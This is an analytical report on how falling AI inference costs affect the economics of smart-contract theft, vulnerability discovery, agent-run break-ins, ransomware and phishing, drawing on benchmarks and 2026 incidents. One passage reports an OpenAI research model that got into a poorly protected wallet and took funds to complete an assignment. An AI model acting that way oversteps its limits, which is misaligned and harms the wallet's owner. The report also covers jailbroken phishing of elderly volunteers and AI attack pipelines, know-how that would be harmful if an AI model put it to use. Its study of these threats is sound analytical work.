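The $218 margin leaves about 8 cents per contract for everything except the model. One calculation in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) includes $3 per contract for infrastructure. With that cost added, the scan loses about $8,300, and it would still lose about $5,200 if the model cost a tenth as much. An efficient attacker could probably spend much less than $3, but once the model is cheap, whether the scan makes a profit depends on these other costs.

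Simulated takings may also overstate what a real thief would get. The agent in SCONE-bench starts with a million coins, and no one on the copied blockchain reacts to what it does. The smaller flaw allows one comparison with a real theft. The agent's exploit was worth about $1,200 in simulation, and a real attacker used the same flaw to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it.

That attacker also shows how quickly a rival can act. Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the money exposed by the larger flaw when an anonymous volunteer took it first and returned it to its owners. If a thief had a 50% chance of being beaten to each flaw, the scan's expected takings would halve to $1,847, which is $1,629 less than the scan cost.

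Cheaper inference also helps rival attackers. If the scan cost a tenth as much, ten attackers could each run it, split the $3,694 equally and each make a profit of about $20. Competition would remove nearly all the profit, but the victims would lose the same amount, probably sooner. Attackers' profits are therefore a poor measure of the harm cheaper models cause.

A thief must then turn the stolen coins into usable money. This is easier in one respect than emptying a bank account, because no bank can reverse the transfer. But exchanges and investigators can trace coins on a public ledger and sometimes freeze them. Global Ledger's *NEW REPORT*, on the first half of 2026, found that victims recovered more than before and that stolen coins took slightly longer to reach the first identifiable place for laundering them. If cashing out takes 6% of the proceeds, the original scan no longer makes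 a profit. If the model's price fell to a tenth, the thief could give up 90% of the proceeds and still make a profit.

### Fewer tokens and better models

For contracts attacked after March 2025, the median number of tokens used in a successful exploit fell by 70% over four generations of Claude models. Xiao and colleagues conclude that attackers can get about 3.4 times as many successful exploits for the same amount of computing as they could six months earlier.

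A 70% saving would cut the cost of the scan to about $1,040 and raise the profit to about $2,650. But the researchers measured the saving on successful attempts, and 2,847 of the 2,849 runs in the scan found nothing. A model that reaches an exploit faster might still run just as long on a secure contract before stopping.

In May 2026 Anthropic ran an updated test on 12 contracts whose exploitation became public after January 1, 2026. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and stole $35 million in simulation, while the next-best model stole about $20 million. Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back from general release, partly because of its skill at exploiting ordinary software. The amount stolen in simulation had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, compared with every 1.1 months before it.

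That doubling time depends heavily on a few high-value contracts. One of the 12 belonged to Truebit, and only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 exploited it. The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) describes a real theft from Truebit in January. If the simulated theft was close in size to the real one, this contract accounted for most of the $35 million. The figures also count the money taken without subtracting the thief's costs, and the test again used contracts with known flaws. The results do show that weaker models could not exploit some of the most valuable flaws even with eight tries, so a price cut on those models would have helped a thief little.

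Results conflict in other tests of agents on real incidents. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (March 2026) gave five agents six hours on each of 22 past thefts, and none of the 110 attempts produced a profitable exploit. The agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) found that the best set-up could exploit 43.7% of contracts from past thefts. The top agent, built on GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation over 200 cases, at a cost of $2.39 a case. Newer models and differences in the tools supplied may each explain part of the gap.

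### The break-even point for attackers and defenders

Gervais and Zhou built A1, a system that gives a general-purpose model six tools for studying a contract and up to five tries at an exploit, with feedback from a simulated blockchain after each. They tested six models twice on each of 36 past incidents. At least one model succeeded on 26 of them. The successful exploits were worth $9.33 million in total, of which $8.59 million came from a single incident. *V2E* (2026) rebuilt A1 from its published description and solved 22 of the 36.

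The most expensive model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54% of its runs at an average cost of $3.59 each. Qwen3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 18% of its runs at about 3 cents each. When every contract has a flaw, Qwen3 costs far less per success, about 17 cents compared with $6.62 for o3-pro. But a thief scanning unknown contracts also has to consider the flaws each model would miss. If one contract in a thousand has a flaw, the extra $3.56 per contract for o3-pro is worth paying only if the average flaw is worth more than about $9,900. Attackers after smaller sums would do better with Qwen3.

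Gervais and Zhou then ask what happens when an attacker and a defender both scan every new contract with the same tool. Let *ρ* be the share of contracts with a flaw, and suppose that each side has an even chance of finding a flaw first. An attacker who captures the full value *V* makes, on average,

*ρV*/2 − *c*

per scan, and so breaks even at *V* = 2*c*/*ρ*. With *c* = $3 and *ρ* = 0.1%, that is $6,000. A defender who reports the flaw and receives a reward of 10% breaks even only at ten times as much, $60,000.

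Both thresholds are probably too low. The $3 is supposed to be near the top of o3-pro's cost range, but its average run cost $3.59. The formula also assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. With the measured cost and success rate, the attacker's break-even value rises to about $9,100 to $13,200, depending on how often both sides miss the same flaws. The paper also claims that o3-pro stays profitable at a 0.1% flaw rate even if scanning starts 30 days late, which is inconsistent with its own inputs. After a delay of only seven days, the expected revenue is at most $4.20 per contract, while costs are about $6. A caption elsewhere in the paper gives a required flaw rate of 0.6%, which is more plausible.

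Cheaper inference lowers both thresholds but leaves the tenfold gap between them, which comes entirely from the size of the reward. The gap applies to outsiders who hunt for rewards, not to a contract's owner. An owner who scans before release has no rival to beat and may save the contract's full value. On Gervais and Zhou's assumptions, if a thief would otherwise have found the flaw, the owner breaks even when the contract holds *c*/*ρ*, or $3,000, which is half the attacker's threshold. If inference cost a tenth as much, the owner would break even at $300.

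A lower price doesn't remove every obstacle for owners. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the best agent could fix only 23.4% of flaws, about half the share that agents could exploit. Better search may help agents fix more. eWeek's *OpenAI Just Showed That AI Can Drain a Crypto Wallet… on Purpose* reports that in OpenAI's own smart contract test, a small hint about where to look raised success at fixing flaws from 39% to 94%. But a better model may find a way to exploit a contract that passed a scan a year earlier, and owners often can't rewrite code that is already on a blockchain. Some contracts have no active owner. Of two flawed contracts, Xiao and colleagues got no reply from the developers of one and found no way to contact the developer of the other.

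### Thefts in 2026

A blockchain records a thief's transactions but not the tools the thief used. Natalie Newson, an investigator at the security firm CertiK, says in Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026) that it can be difficult to prove whether AI helped find a flaw. Most attributions therefore rest on circumstantial evidence.

*AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets* (Schenck, 2026) describes the clearest case of an agent stealing cryptocurrency on its own, though the theft did not involve a flaw in a contract. It reports that in June an OpenAI research model needed funds for an assignment, got into a poorly protected wallet and took a small amount. *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (OECD, 2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, attributes a $4.7 million theft to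 attackers with AI tools but offers little evidence.

Thieves took much larger sums in April, almost $600 million in two thefts. According to Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), the analysis firm TRM Labs believes the attackers, probably groups linked to North Korea, used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. Even if that's right, these were not cases of an agent finding a contract bug for a few dollars. The security firm Hacken traces 88% of the money stolen that quarter to compromised keys and infrastructure. Contract flaws accounted for 44 of the 67 incidents but only about 11% of the losses.

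The number of thefts fits what cheaper search for flaws should produce. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports the highest count ever for a six-month period, while losses from DeFi exploits were 74% below their 2022 peak. The investor Haseeb Qureshi, who calls fears of an AI hacking wave a false alarm, notes that the median theft is getting smaller. That is reassuring about total losses, but it would also happen if thieves had started attacking contracts that previously weren't worth the effort because they held too little money. CertiK counted 73 thefts in six months from flawed contracts that were at least a year old, against 45 in all of 2025. The growing stock of old contracts explains some of the rise, but probably not a rate more than three times as high.

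The cost of running AI is unlikely to have held back the larger thefts. The contract exploits that Hacken counted brought in about $1.9 million each on average, roughly a thousand times what it cost to find a flaw with GPT-5 in October 2025. Contracts that hold more money attract more scrutiny, so their remaining flaws must be harder to find, but a thief who expected $1.9 million could have spent hundreds of times the GPT-5 cost on finding one.

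## Finding software flaws and breaking into networks

A thief can turn a flaw in a smart contract into money within minutes. To profit from a flaw in a web browser or an operating system, a thief must first build a working attack, reach a victim's machine and find something there worth stealing. Cheaper AI affects these steps by different amounts, so the cost of finding a flaw is a poor guide to the cost of a break-in.

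### What Claude models found in 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them high severity. Anthropic announced the stronger Mythos Preview in April, and Mozilla later credited it with finding 271 bugs during work on Firefox 150, 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources that April. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) collect these figures in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* and point out that Mozilla's engineers built the model into their existing system for generating tests, and added steps to discard duplicates, check the results and release fixes.

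Anthropic didn't publish the cost of the March search, but it gave figures for two others. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, report that a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found several dozen bugs, one of them 27 years old. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws.

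The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but this understates the price of finding it, because nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. The full $20,000 overstates it, because that also paid for all the other finds. Pesoli and his co-authors calculate that each find cost at most $417 to $833, if "several dozen" means 24 to 48. Some of these finds may be minor. Even the most serious one lets an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine but not take control of it, so paying for the whole search would not have given an attacker a way in.

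### From a suspected bug to a working attack

A possible problem that a model reports in software is only a suspected bug. It becomes a confirmed flaw once the software's developers agree that it is a real security problem. An exploit uses the flaw to do something the developers meant to prevent, such as running an attacker's code. Modern phones and browsers have several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs a chain of exploits, and the chain must work reliably on a real target.

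Public claims often fail to separate these categories. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports on Firefox and says Mozilla confirmed every one as a true positive. Pesoli and colleagues count only the 22 accepted security flaws, which gives a success rate of 19.6%. Both figures can be right, since a bug can be real without being a security problem, and several reports may concern the same flaw.

Few bugs make it to the later stages. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. The model caused 595 crashes at the two lowest severity levels and took complete control of ten targets. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 crashes at those levels and never took complete control of a target.

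The gap between the two models was even wider when Anthropic asked them to exploit flaws it had already found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 produced two crude exploits in several hundred attempts, for about $4,000 in total, or $2,000 each. Mythos Preview produced 181. If Anthropic made about as many attempts with Mythos Preview and each attempt cost the same, each exploit cost about $22. If each attempt cost five times as much, each exploit cost about $110. So a single new model probably cut the cost per exploit by more than a year of falling prices would, even at the average thirteenfold yearly drop that Roodman and Bye measured.

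Those exploits worked only with some of Firefox's protections switched off, and the browser's other defences would have stopped the two that Opus 4.6 wrote. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, asks models to exploit 41 old flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. Models must also get past one of Chrome's defences, the sandbox that confines that code. Cheng and colleagues report that every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview also ran its own code in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any case with the standard set-up. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, though the benchmark's developers checked the results. Cheaper access to the weaker models would have helped little with the last step of these attacks.

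### Can cheap models find the same flaws?

In response to the Mythos results, the security firm AISLE said that small, cheap models can find many of the same flaws. If so, attackers could already do much of what Anthropic was trying to prevent, and for far less money.

Pesoli and colleagues reply that recognizing a known flaw is much easier than discovering one, because someone has already picked out the part of the program that contains it. A model may be able to recognize a flaw when given the right file but still need many failed runs to find that file. They propose measuring how much time and money a model spends before its first useful find when nobody has told it where to look.

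The size of the difference depends on false alarms. Suppose a small model can read a file for one cent and spots a serious flaw whenever there is one. Anthropic's search of Firefox covered nearly 6,000 files, which this model could read for about $60. But if it also raises a false alarm on one in ten files without a serious flaw, it would produce about 600 false reports. If an expert charging $150 an hour needed an hour to check each report, checking them all would cost about $90,000, even if only one flaw were real.

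A stronger model could check the reports instead. At $5 a report, this would cost about $3,000, a tenth of the cost of having the stronger model read every file. Pesoli and colleagues also suggest using small models as a first filter, and attackers could do the same. The filter must rarely miss a real flaw, or it will save money by discarding the most valuable finds.

For flaws that corrupt a computer's memory, checking costs almost nothing, because a standard tool detects the error when the program runs. Anthropic's researchers found no false positives in FFmpeg for this reason. AISLE's argument is strongest here, since a cheap model can be wrong most of the time and still be useful. It is weaker for flaws of logic, such as a login page that lets in someone who never gave a password, because the program doesn't crash and someone has to work out what its developers intended. Cheap checking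 also doesn't close the gap on ExploitBench, where the weaker models already had the flaw to work with but could not get past the defences.

### When checking costs more than searching

Pesoli and colleagues express the cost of a confirmed flaw as

cost per confirmed flaw = (*C*_G + *C*_V) / (*N* × *π*),

where *C*_G is the cost of generating the reports, *C*_V is the cost of checking them, *N* is the number of reports and *π* is the share that turn out to be real flaws. This is the expected cost per success again, with the bill for checking added to the bill for tokens.

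In a hypothetical search, a model produces 500 reports of possible software flaws at $4 each. An expert spends an hour checking each report, at $150 an hour, and confirms one in five. The model costs $2,000 and the checking costs $75,000, so each of the 100 confirmed flaws costs $770, of which $20 is for the model.

| Change to the search | Tokens | Checking | Confirmed flaws | Cost per confirmed flaw |
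|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $75,000 | 100 | $770 |
| Tokens at a tenth of the price | $200 | $75,000 | 100 | $752 |
| Two reports in five are real | $2,000 | $75,000 | 200 | $385 |
| Each check takes six minutes | $2,000 | $7,500 | 100 | $95 |
| Weaker model at a tenth of the price, one report in twenty is real | $200 | $75,000 | 25 | $3,008 |

Cutting the price tenfold saves just over 2%. Switching to the weaker model saves $1,800 on tokens but makes each confirmed flaw almost four times as expensive.

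For the real Firefox search, Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports would have cost $255 to $2,545 per accepted flaw. They estimate that model use cost $227 to $909 per accepted flaw, assuming the search cost $5,000 to $20,000 in total. The checking estimate rests on guesses about hours and wages, and they use it only to see whether human time could matter. It clearly could, but the ranges overlap too much to show whether checking or model use cost more.

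Better models may also reduce the cost of checking. Anthropic hired security contractors to review reports from Mythos Preview before sending them to developers. In 89% of 198 reviews, the contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model. If that rate holds for the thousands of other reports, a searcher could skip most of the human review, and tokens would again make up much of the total cost.

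Attackers can skip more of this work than defenders can. They can test exploits on a private copy of the program and discard the ones that fail. They don't need to explain the flaw to anyone, rate its severity or write a fix.

### Why phone exploits cost millions

Brokers buy exploits from their developers and resell them, mostly to governments. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser. These prices look far too high compared with a $20,000 search or a $2,000 exploit.

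The broker, however, wants a chain that works on current phones, needs no mistake from the victim, leaves little trace and that nobody else has. If a chain has five steps and each works 95% of the time, the whole chain works only 77% of the time. A failed attempt may also reveal the flaw to the phone's manufacturer, which can fix it for every customer. A seller therefore has to do far more testing than the crude Firefox exploits received.

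The price of a chain also depends on how many teams can build it. If a hundred teams could build the same chain for $50,000, no broker would pay one of them $5 million. Cheap search would also make the chain less valuable, because another team might find and report one of its flaws, and the chain would stop working. Prices could therefore fall a long way and still stay above the cost of the tokens, as long as some buyers will pay for secrecy and reliability. Pesoli and colleagues expect unverified reports to become nearly worthless and dependable chains to stay expensive.

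That forecast relies partly on evidence from Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview soon overtook. Mythos Preview has written a browser exploit that links four flaws and escapes two layers of confinement. On Linux, it turned an ordinary user's access into full control nearly a dozen times, combining two to four flaws each time. It also found many Linux flaws that an outsider could trigger, but several thousand scans produced no working exploit that an outsider could use over a network. Anthropic's staff helped the model make at least some of its browser exploits more powerful. The 2024 prices predate these results, so they can't show how much the market has changed since.

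Most criminals never bought unknown software flaws. They use the cheapest way in, and stolen passwords or a bribed employee often cost less than an unknown flaw. Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of breaches, found in 2025 that attackers got in through software flaws in 20% of cases and through stolen credentials in 22%. The security company Mandiant put flaws at 33% and credentials at 16% among the cases it investigated. Many of those flaws were already publicly known. Cheaper unknown flaws help an ordinary criminal only once they cost less than these other routes.

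### Attackers and defenders who must patch

Attackers and defenders can use the same search to find flaws, but a defender then has to write a fix, make sure that it breaks nothing else, release it and wait for customers to install it. As of April 2026, developers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found, partly because Anthropic limited how fast it sent them reports.

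A fix can help attackers at first, because it shows where the flaw was. Anyone who hasn't installed it stays exposed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. The model chose 40 that looked usable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Experts used to need days or weeks for this kind of work, which gave customers time to update. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* adds that one agent saved time and money by building on a different model's progress, so a half-repaired system may be cheaper to attack the second time.

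Defenders have advantages too. They have the source code, the tests and the authority to change the program, and when they fix a flaw, they remove it for every attacker. If they fix 90% of the findable flaws in a program, an attacker must search roughly ten times as long to find each remaining one. Anthropic expects defenders to gain more in the long run but concedes that attackers could gain more in the short run. lucavauda's *Failure got cheap* reports that Anthropic has put $100 million in usage credits behind its programme to give defenders early access. That would pay for 5,000 searches the size of the one on OpenBSD.

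But spending more on tokens doesn't give the people who maintain the software more time. If a volunteer project has 40 hours a month for security and each report takes an hour to check, it can check 40 reports. If one in five is right, the volunteers confirm eight flaws a month and have no time left to fix them. Ten times as many reports wouldn't raise that number. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that depend on such projects to check their own findings, supply a fix with each one, and judge the effort by how many fixes are accepted per hour of the maintainers' time.

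Restrictions on models can also hurt defenders. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's staff first turned to a closed model, which refused to help, so they used a Chinese open-weight model instead (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*).

Figures from the security company VulnCheck suggest that attackers already had plenty of flaws to choose from. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws published in 2025, but by the end of the year it could confirm real attacks on only about 1% of all the flaws published that year. Some attacks go unnoticed, and some of the exploits were AI-written code that may not work. Still, so many flaws apparently went unused that cheaper discovery alone might not lead to many more attacks. The speed of some attacks is more worrying. Of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck first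 saw attackers use in 2025, 29% were used on or before the day they were published, when few customers could have installed a fix.

### A hundred break-ins for $5,000

The best public record of what an agent-run break-in costs comes from control panels that criminals left unsecured. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found more than 20 exposed panels running Cairn, a free tool that coordinates several AI agents toward a goal. Fagerland's *Inside Cairn* (2026) attributes 14 of them to one Chinese-speaking operation, whose targets were mostly businesses in the United States, Japan and Australia.

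*How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that the hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions on how to attack and sent them against more than 1,200 sites, most of them online shops. The agents broke into over 100 sites, or roughly 8%. They used a mixture of DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code, and Fagerland estimated that the tokens cost about $5,000, which is about $4 per target and $50 per successful break-in.

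A typical successful break-in took 23 hours. A hundred of them add up to 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The agents completed them in about three weeks. A skilled human might have needed fewer hours per site, but would have been very unlikely to work for the equivalent of $2 an hour.

Whether the price of tokens mattered depends on what each break-in was worth, which nobody outside the operation knows. If the hacker could sell access to a shop for $200, the campaign would bring in $20,000 and make $15,000 after paying for tokens. At ten times the token price, it would lose $30,000. If access sold for $2,000, the campaign would make a large profit at either price. Fagerland believes the group wanted lasting access to payment systems to make money from them later, and Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took, if any. Deere, one of the victims,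 said it had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The $50 therefore covers only the break-in, and the rest of the crime may have cost much more or never happened.

The sample is also biased, because Fagerland could watch only criminals careless enough to leave a panel open. More careful ones may spend their money better. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, calls the campaign inefficient and relatively expensive because the hacker left everything to the tool. The campaign did not require a model like Mythos Preview, and Sanabria says most of the weaknesses the agents found were basic ones that developers know how to prevent.

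### Other reports of AI-run attacks

Several security companies describe similar attacks, but most of them sell protection against these attacks, and their reports count different things. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), CrowdStrike says that one group aimed another free tool, Artex, at more than 200 organizations in 11 days. These were targets, and we can't tell from the figure how many the group got into. Palo Alto Networks describes 25 operations against at least 19 organizations. The FBI, which doesn't sell protection, warned in November that some attackers using Artex had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

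The clearest report of loss comes from Gambit Security, which in September documented a series of attacks with AI agents on 25 companies. The thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records. Even at ten cents each, the records would be worth $60,000 to a thief, enough to pay for 1,200 break-ins at the price in the Cairn case.

Amazon found attackers using Artex to steal access to AI models, then using that access to attack others without paying for the tokens.

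It is harder to know how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. In November an unknown group got malicious code onto about 178 major websites in less than a day, apparently without using AI, by tampering with a service that all the sites used. In June the security firm ReliaQuest concluded that AI had made attacks cheaper and faster without fundamentally changing how intruders work (summarized in Muncaster, 2026, *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest*). The autumn campaigns also used no fundamentally new methods, though agents were by then doing far more of the work.

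### Ransomware for 70 cents

A criminal who has broken into a network can make money with ransomware, by locking the victim's files or threatening to publish them, and demanding payment. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype they built at New York University, in which a language model carries out the attack on an infected machine, from choosing files to writing the ransom note. One run used 23,000 tokens and cost about $0.70 at the GPT-5 rates given in the paper.

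That works out at about $30 per million tokens. At DeepSeek's off-peak price for V4 Flash output, the tokens in the 70-cent run would cost about 1.5 cents. The saving would make almost no difference to a criminal, because a 70-cent run added to a $50 break-in is only 1.4% of the model bill.

The researchers argue that automation will make small victims worth attacking. Gangs have so far concentrated on large ones, with average payouts above $2 million by 2025. If one victim in twenty pays $2,000, each infected machine brings in $100 on average, about twice the $50.70 spent on models. But the prototype starts on a machine that is already infected, and the researchers didn't model negotiation or payment. If a person must spend two hours bargaining with each victim who responds, labour will again limit how many victims a criminal can pursue.

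The cheapest model may also do the job badly. The smaller of the two open-weight models tested wrote correct encryption code in only one of the eight runs where the attack otherwise worked, while the larger one always got it right. A criminal could work around most of the errors when unlocking the files. In rare cases, though, an error could destroy the files permanently, and victims who hear that paying doesn't get files back have less reason to pay.

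### The Binance theft

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, staging sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

The AI tool used in the theft belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal considers this the only new element and says the other steps needed no AI. Even if the thieves had spent $1 million on their own models, that would have been 0.016% of what they took, and a price a hundred times higher would not have deterred them. They needed patience, people who could deceive Binance's staff, and a government that would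 not arrest them.

### Had cost been holding attackers back?

Sanabria argues that criminals have long had more ways to break in than time to use them. In his example, the 2016 theft of data from Uber, two criminals paid a programmer for a script that tested leaked passwords, and it found more than 100,000 that worked. They ranked the companies they could now break into by the popularity of their websites, and Uber ranked first. By the time they were arrested, they had used only one other set, so 99.997% of the working passwords went unused.

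This is one case, and the arrest cut it short. The thieves also started with the most attractive company, so many of the remaining passwords may have led to nothing worth stealing. Florêncio and Herley gave the same explanation for why most careless people escape harm, and if it holds, cheap labour would change little. If Sanabria is right, cheap agents should lead to many more attacks on ordinary companies that were previously not worth a person's time.

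The Cairn campaign looks more like what Sanabria predicts. Its targets were real but mostly ordinary shops, with traffic between 200,000 and 1.5 million according to the hacker's instructions, and many had weaknesses that a competent human could have exploited years earlier. In February, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) had argued in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that security had depended for over a decade on the scarcity of skilled attackers, and that agents need only a low success rate to be profitable. They assumed that an agent could try each extra target at almost no cost. In practice each try cost about $4, which is little to spend on attacking an online shop but far too much for a target worth a few cents.

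So the cost of labour had probably been holding back attacks on targets of middling value, but falling token prices didn't necessarily remove that obstacle. If an equally capable model had existed a year earlier at 13 times the price, the same campaign would have cost $65,000, or $650 per break-in. An established extortion gang could have paid that, though a careless amateur might not have been able to. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Forlini that attacks by agents are spreading mainly because the models have become much better at code and at acting on their own. Free tools such as Cairn then spared criminals the work of building a system around the models.

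The price of running AI probably determined who could take part and how far down the list of targets they could afford to go. A hacker with $5,000 can now work through a long list of targets without doing each break-in by hand, which the Uber thieves couldn't do. But the group behind the Cairn campaign seems to have been storing up access to shops for later, much as the Uber thieves had stored up passwords. If the group has no cheap way to make money from that access, most of it may go unused too.

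## Phishing, phone scams and other fraud

A fraudster can persuade a victim to hand over money or a password without breaking into a network. Much of that work is talking to people, which language models do cheaply, so if falling prices affect any kind of harm, they should affect fraud.

### What a model does in a fraud

Most frauds have five steps. The fraudster finds people who might pay, contacts them, talks to them until they agree, receives the money, and moves it to where no bank or police force can recover it. The conversation is a single message in phishing but can last months in a romance scam.

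A model can do much of the first three steps. It can read what people have posted online, write to them in their own language and answer their questions. Receiving and moving money depend on things that spending on tokens doesn't provide, such as payment accounts and people willing to open them in their names. The largest saving is in the conversation, which used to take a person's time with every potential victim, including the many who never paid.

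### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why emails that promise a share of a secret fortune so often mention a country that many people associate with scams. In one online collection, 51% of these emails named Nigeria and 34% named another West African country. A less notorious country would surely get more replies.

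Herley argues that an outlandish story helps the scammer by putting sceptical people off at the start, so those who do reply are more likely to pay. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a lot of correspondence, and the scammer has wasted that time if the person backs out before paying.

Let *d* be the share of people who would pay if approached, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of approaching someone who won't pay. Approaching everyone is profitable when *dG* > (1 − *d*)*C*, or

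*d* > *C*/(*G* + *C*).

If 1% of people would pay, approaching everyone is profitable only when the gain from each payer is more than 99 times the cost of a failed approach. Otherwise the scammer must be selective, and will miss some people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer, given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, can tell which is which nine times in ten. The most profitable strategy then reaches 82% of those who would pay if they make up one in ten of the population, but only 34% if they make up one in a hundred, because pursuing the rest would waste too much effort on people who never pay.

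Herley inferred all this from the wording of the emails and did not test it on scammers. The blog flyingpenguin, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls the premise close to a tautology and points out that victims often go ahead despite warnings from friends and banks. That is a fair objection to treating victims as simply gullible, but the arithmetic still applies whenever answering replies takes labour and most people who reply never pay.

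### When conversation costs almost nothing

Suppose a far-fetched email draws 100 replies, and 10 of those people pay $2,000 each. A plausible email sent to the same list draws 10,000 replies, and 50 people pay.

| Cost of each conversation | Profit from the far-fetched email | Profit from the plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $18,000 | −$100,000 |
| $8 | $19,200 | $20,000 |
| $1 | $19,900 | $90,000 |
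| $0.05 | $19,995 | $99,500 |
| $0.005 | about $20,000 | $99,950 |

The plausible email becomes the better choice for the scammer once a conversation costs less than about $8. Most of the scammer's gain comes by the time the cost has fallen to $1, and going from five cents to half a cent adds almost nothing. Switching to the plausible email gives the scammer five times as many victims and removes the absurd story that used to warn people off.

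Cheaper conversations also make smaller payments worthwhile. One reply in 200 to the plausible email leads to a payment, so if each conversation costs $20, a victim has to pay $4,000 for the scammer to break even, compared with $10 if each conversation costs five cents.

Cheap conversation also weakens Herley's suggested defence of sending scammers decoys who reply but never pay. A thousand decoys would cost this scammer $20,000 at $20 each, but only $50 at five cents each. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) considers using AI agents as the decoys. Decoys could still hurt scammers if they deprived them of something scarcer than tokens. *Send to which account?* (2025), an evaluation of a model that talked to real scammers for five months, notes that decoys can expose the bank accounts where scammers collect money.

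### Trials of automated phishing

The table assumes that a model persuades people as well as a human does. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 101 volunteers, recruited mostly through universities, who expected marketing emails. The study randomly assigned them to four groups. For each person in the AI groups, the study's tool searched the web, wrote a profile and used it to compose an email. The profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

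Only 12% of the volunteers clicked the link in an ordinary phishing email. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. With about 25 people in each group, the true rate for the automated emails could be from 35% to 71%. Their click rate was about 4.5 times that of ordinary phishing, the same gain that human tailoring produced in the older experiment Herley cited in 2010. But tailoring had become cheaper. The tool researched and wrote an email for about four cents, while doing the same work by hand took 34 minutes.

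To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful phish brings in $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payoff, a rate taken from legitimate online marketing. On those assumptions, an automated email brings in $1.72 on average. It costs four cents for the model, one cent for a web domain to send it from, and a minute of someone's time, worth 58 cents at the average US wage or 9 cents at the Russian one. Expert emails lose money at either wage, because each is assumed to take half an hour of labour.

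That comparison is unfair to the human experts because everyone in their group got the same email. The half-hour therefore comes to little more than a minute per recipient, about the same as for the AI emails. Automation has a clear advantage only when the targets are too varied to share one message. The researchers say their analysis probably overstates profits in every case because it leaves out the time needed to turn a click into money.

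Even on their figures, the price of the model matters little. They estimate that building the tool costs $16,120 in labour. A phisher paying Russian wages would have to email 10,213 people to recover that sum, or about 9,960 if the model were free. The share of clicks that pay off matters much more. The phisher needs 2,859 targets if that share is 7.9%, but 54,123 if it is 0.6%.

Later studies are larger, but they have made less progress in measuring losses. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) describes a field experiment by Czybik and colleagues, who used web searches to tailor AI-written emails to around 7,700 people. Writing those emails by hand, at 34 minutes each, would take about 4,400 hours. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) uses people's ratings of how suspicious such emails looked, because sending them to real targets raises ethical problems.

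Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve people (11%) clicked a link in at least one, and about 4.5% of the emails led to a click. Emails from Meta's models accounted for eight of the clicks, and those from DeepSeek and GPT for none. The trial had no comparison group with human-written emails, so it shows that AI-written emails can fool older people but not that they are more effective than human-written ones. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

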